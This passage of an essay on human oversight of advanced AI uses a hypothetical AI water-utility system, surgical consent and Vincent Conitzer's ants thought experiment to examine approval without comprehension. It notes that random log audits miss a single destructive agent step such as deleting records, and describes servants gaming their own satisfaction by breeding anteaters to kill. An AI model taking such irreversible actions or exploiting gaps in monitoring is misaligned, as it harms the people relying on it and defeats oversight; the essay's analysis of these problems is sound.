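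Random sampling is good at finding recurring problems but poor at finding a single disastrous step. If a team doesn't understand 5 percent of its work, an audit of 60 randomly chosen pieces has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one the team can't explain. But if one of the agent's 4,800 steps deletes the utility's records, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen steps has about a 2 percent chance of seeing it, and by then the records are gone. Rare and irreversible steps need a safeguard that blocks them without depending on anyone reading the log.

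Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. That seems right when approval is meant to catch errors, but too strong when it is meant to give permission. Still, a patient can safely understand little about an operation because other people understand it, whereas Bodkin and colleagues worry that soon nobody will understand the AI's work.

### What an adviser's silence tells her

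When a surgeon describes an ear operation and doesn't mention the patient's legs, the patient can assume her legs will be fine. She doesn't have to tell him that she wants to survive. He has a body like hers and would mind most of the same things, so they can leave nearly everything unsaid. This shared understanding sometimes fails even between people, as it did for Nadine Montgomery.

The AI water system may well be able to predict what would worry the manager, but it has no stake of its own because it doesn't drink the water. This is a difference in kind, and it already exists, however small the capability gap. It may not matter much, though, since a doctor who has never been pregnant can advise women about childbirth.

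I think the larger problem is that people can only interpret an adviser's silence if they know roughly what the adviser might do. The patient can assume that an ear surgeon who doesn't mention legs won't operate on them, because the patient knows what ear surgeons do. As the water system gains options that the manager has never imagined, she can infer less and less from its silence about them.

### Humans who serve ants

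In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer takes this to its extreme. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and asks what success would look like to the ants, setting aside whether the humans would obey. He writes about instructions rather than consent, but several of his scenarios correspond to ways of asking for approval.

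In one scenario, humans feel satisfaction when they kill an anteater near an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them beside the ants just to kill the anteaters. The ants would hate this if they knew, but the humans have no way to explain it to them. In another scenario, the humans are allowed to take only actions that ants can recognize. When a deadly fungus arrives, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot develop a drug against it, and many colonies collapse. A town that refused every plan its manager could not understand would meet roughly the same fate if the danger were great enough.

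In a third scenario, which resembles predicted consent, a council of humans works out what the ants would want if they understood what humans do. The council decides to put some of them on spaceships that travel close to the speed of light, so they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about whether ants want this, because an ant that could grasp the question would no longer be much like an ant.

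Even the most confused patient is in a better position than the ants, because she could learn what randomization is with enough time and a good enough explanation. Conitzer considers whether people might similarly be able to understand a superintelligent AI. Perhaps a talented person could just about follow it on any one topic after a lifetime of study, or several generations could do so together. People could then still usefully take part in decisions. But he finds no good reason to be confident that people could follow it, since humans appeared only recently and still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its discovery.

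The example of quantum physics is more encouraging than he allows. Engineers who find the theory baffling use it to build working devices, because it predicts things they can measure. Similarly, the manager can judge a treatment by its measured results even if she can't follow the chemistry. Her position becomes like the ants' only when she also lacks the concepts to understand the results, and so couldn't say what would count as the plan going wrong.

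More time, more reviewers or a smaller first step can narrow the differences between a surgeon and an AI system, until no amount of help would let anyone judge the result. At that point the difference is one of kind. The manager might not notice, because a good explanation from the AI could make her feel that she understood. She could test this by using the explanation to predict something the AI hasn't told her, such as the pressure at a particular hydrant next Tuesday afternoon, and then reading the gauge. If her predictions and her engineers' are no better than guesses, the explanation has only made them feel that they understand.

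Conitzer also thinks AI is more likely to be vastly superior in some respects and still inferior in others. If so, the utility's staff may no longer be able to judge the system's chemistry but still be able to find mistakes in its budgets. The utility would have to ask, for each kind of proposal, whether anyone can judge the result, and ask again whenever the developer installs a new version.
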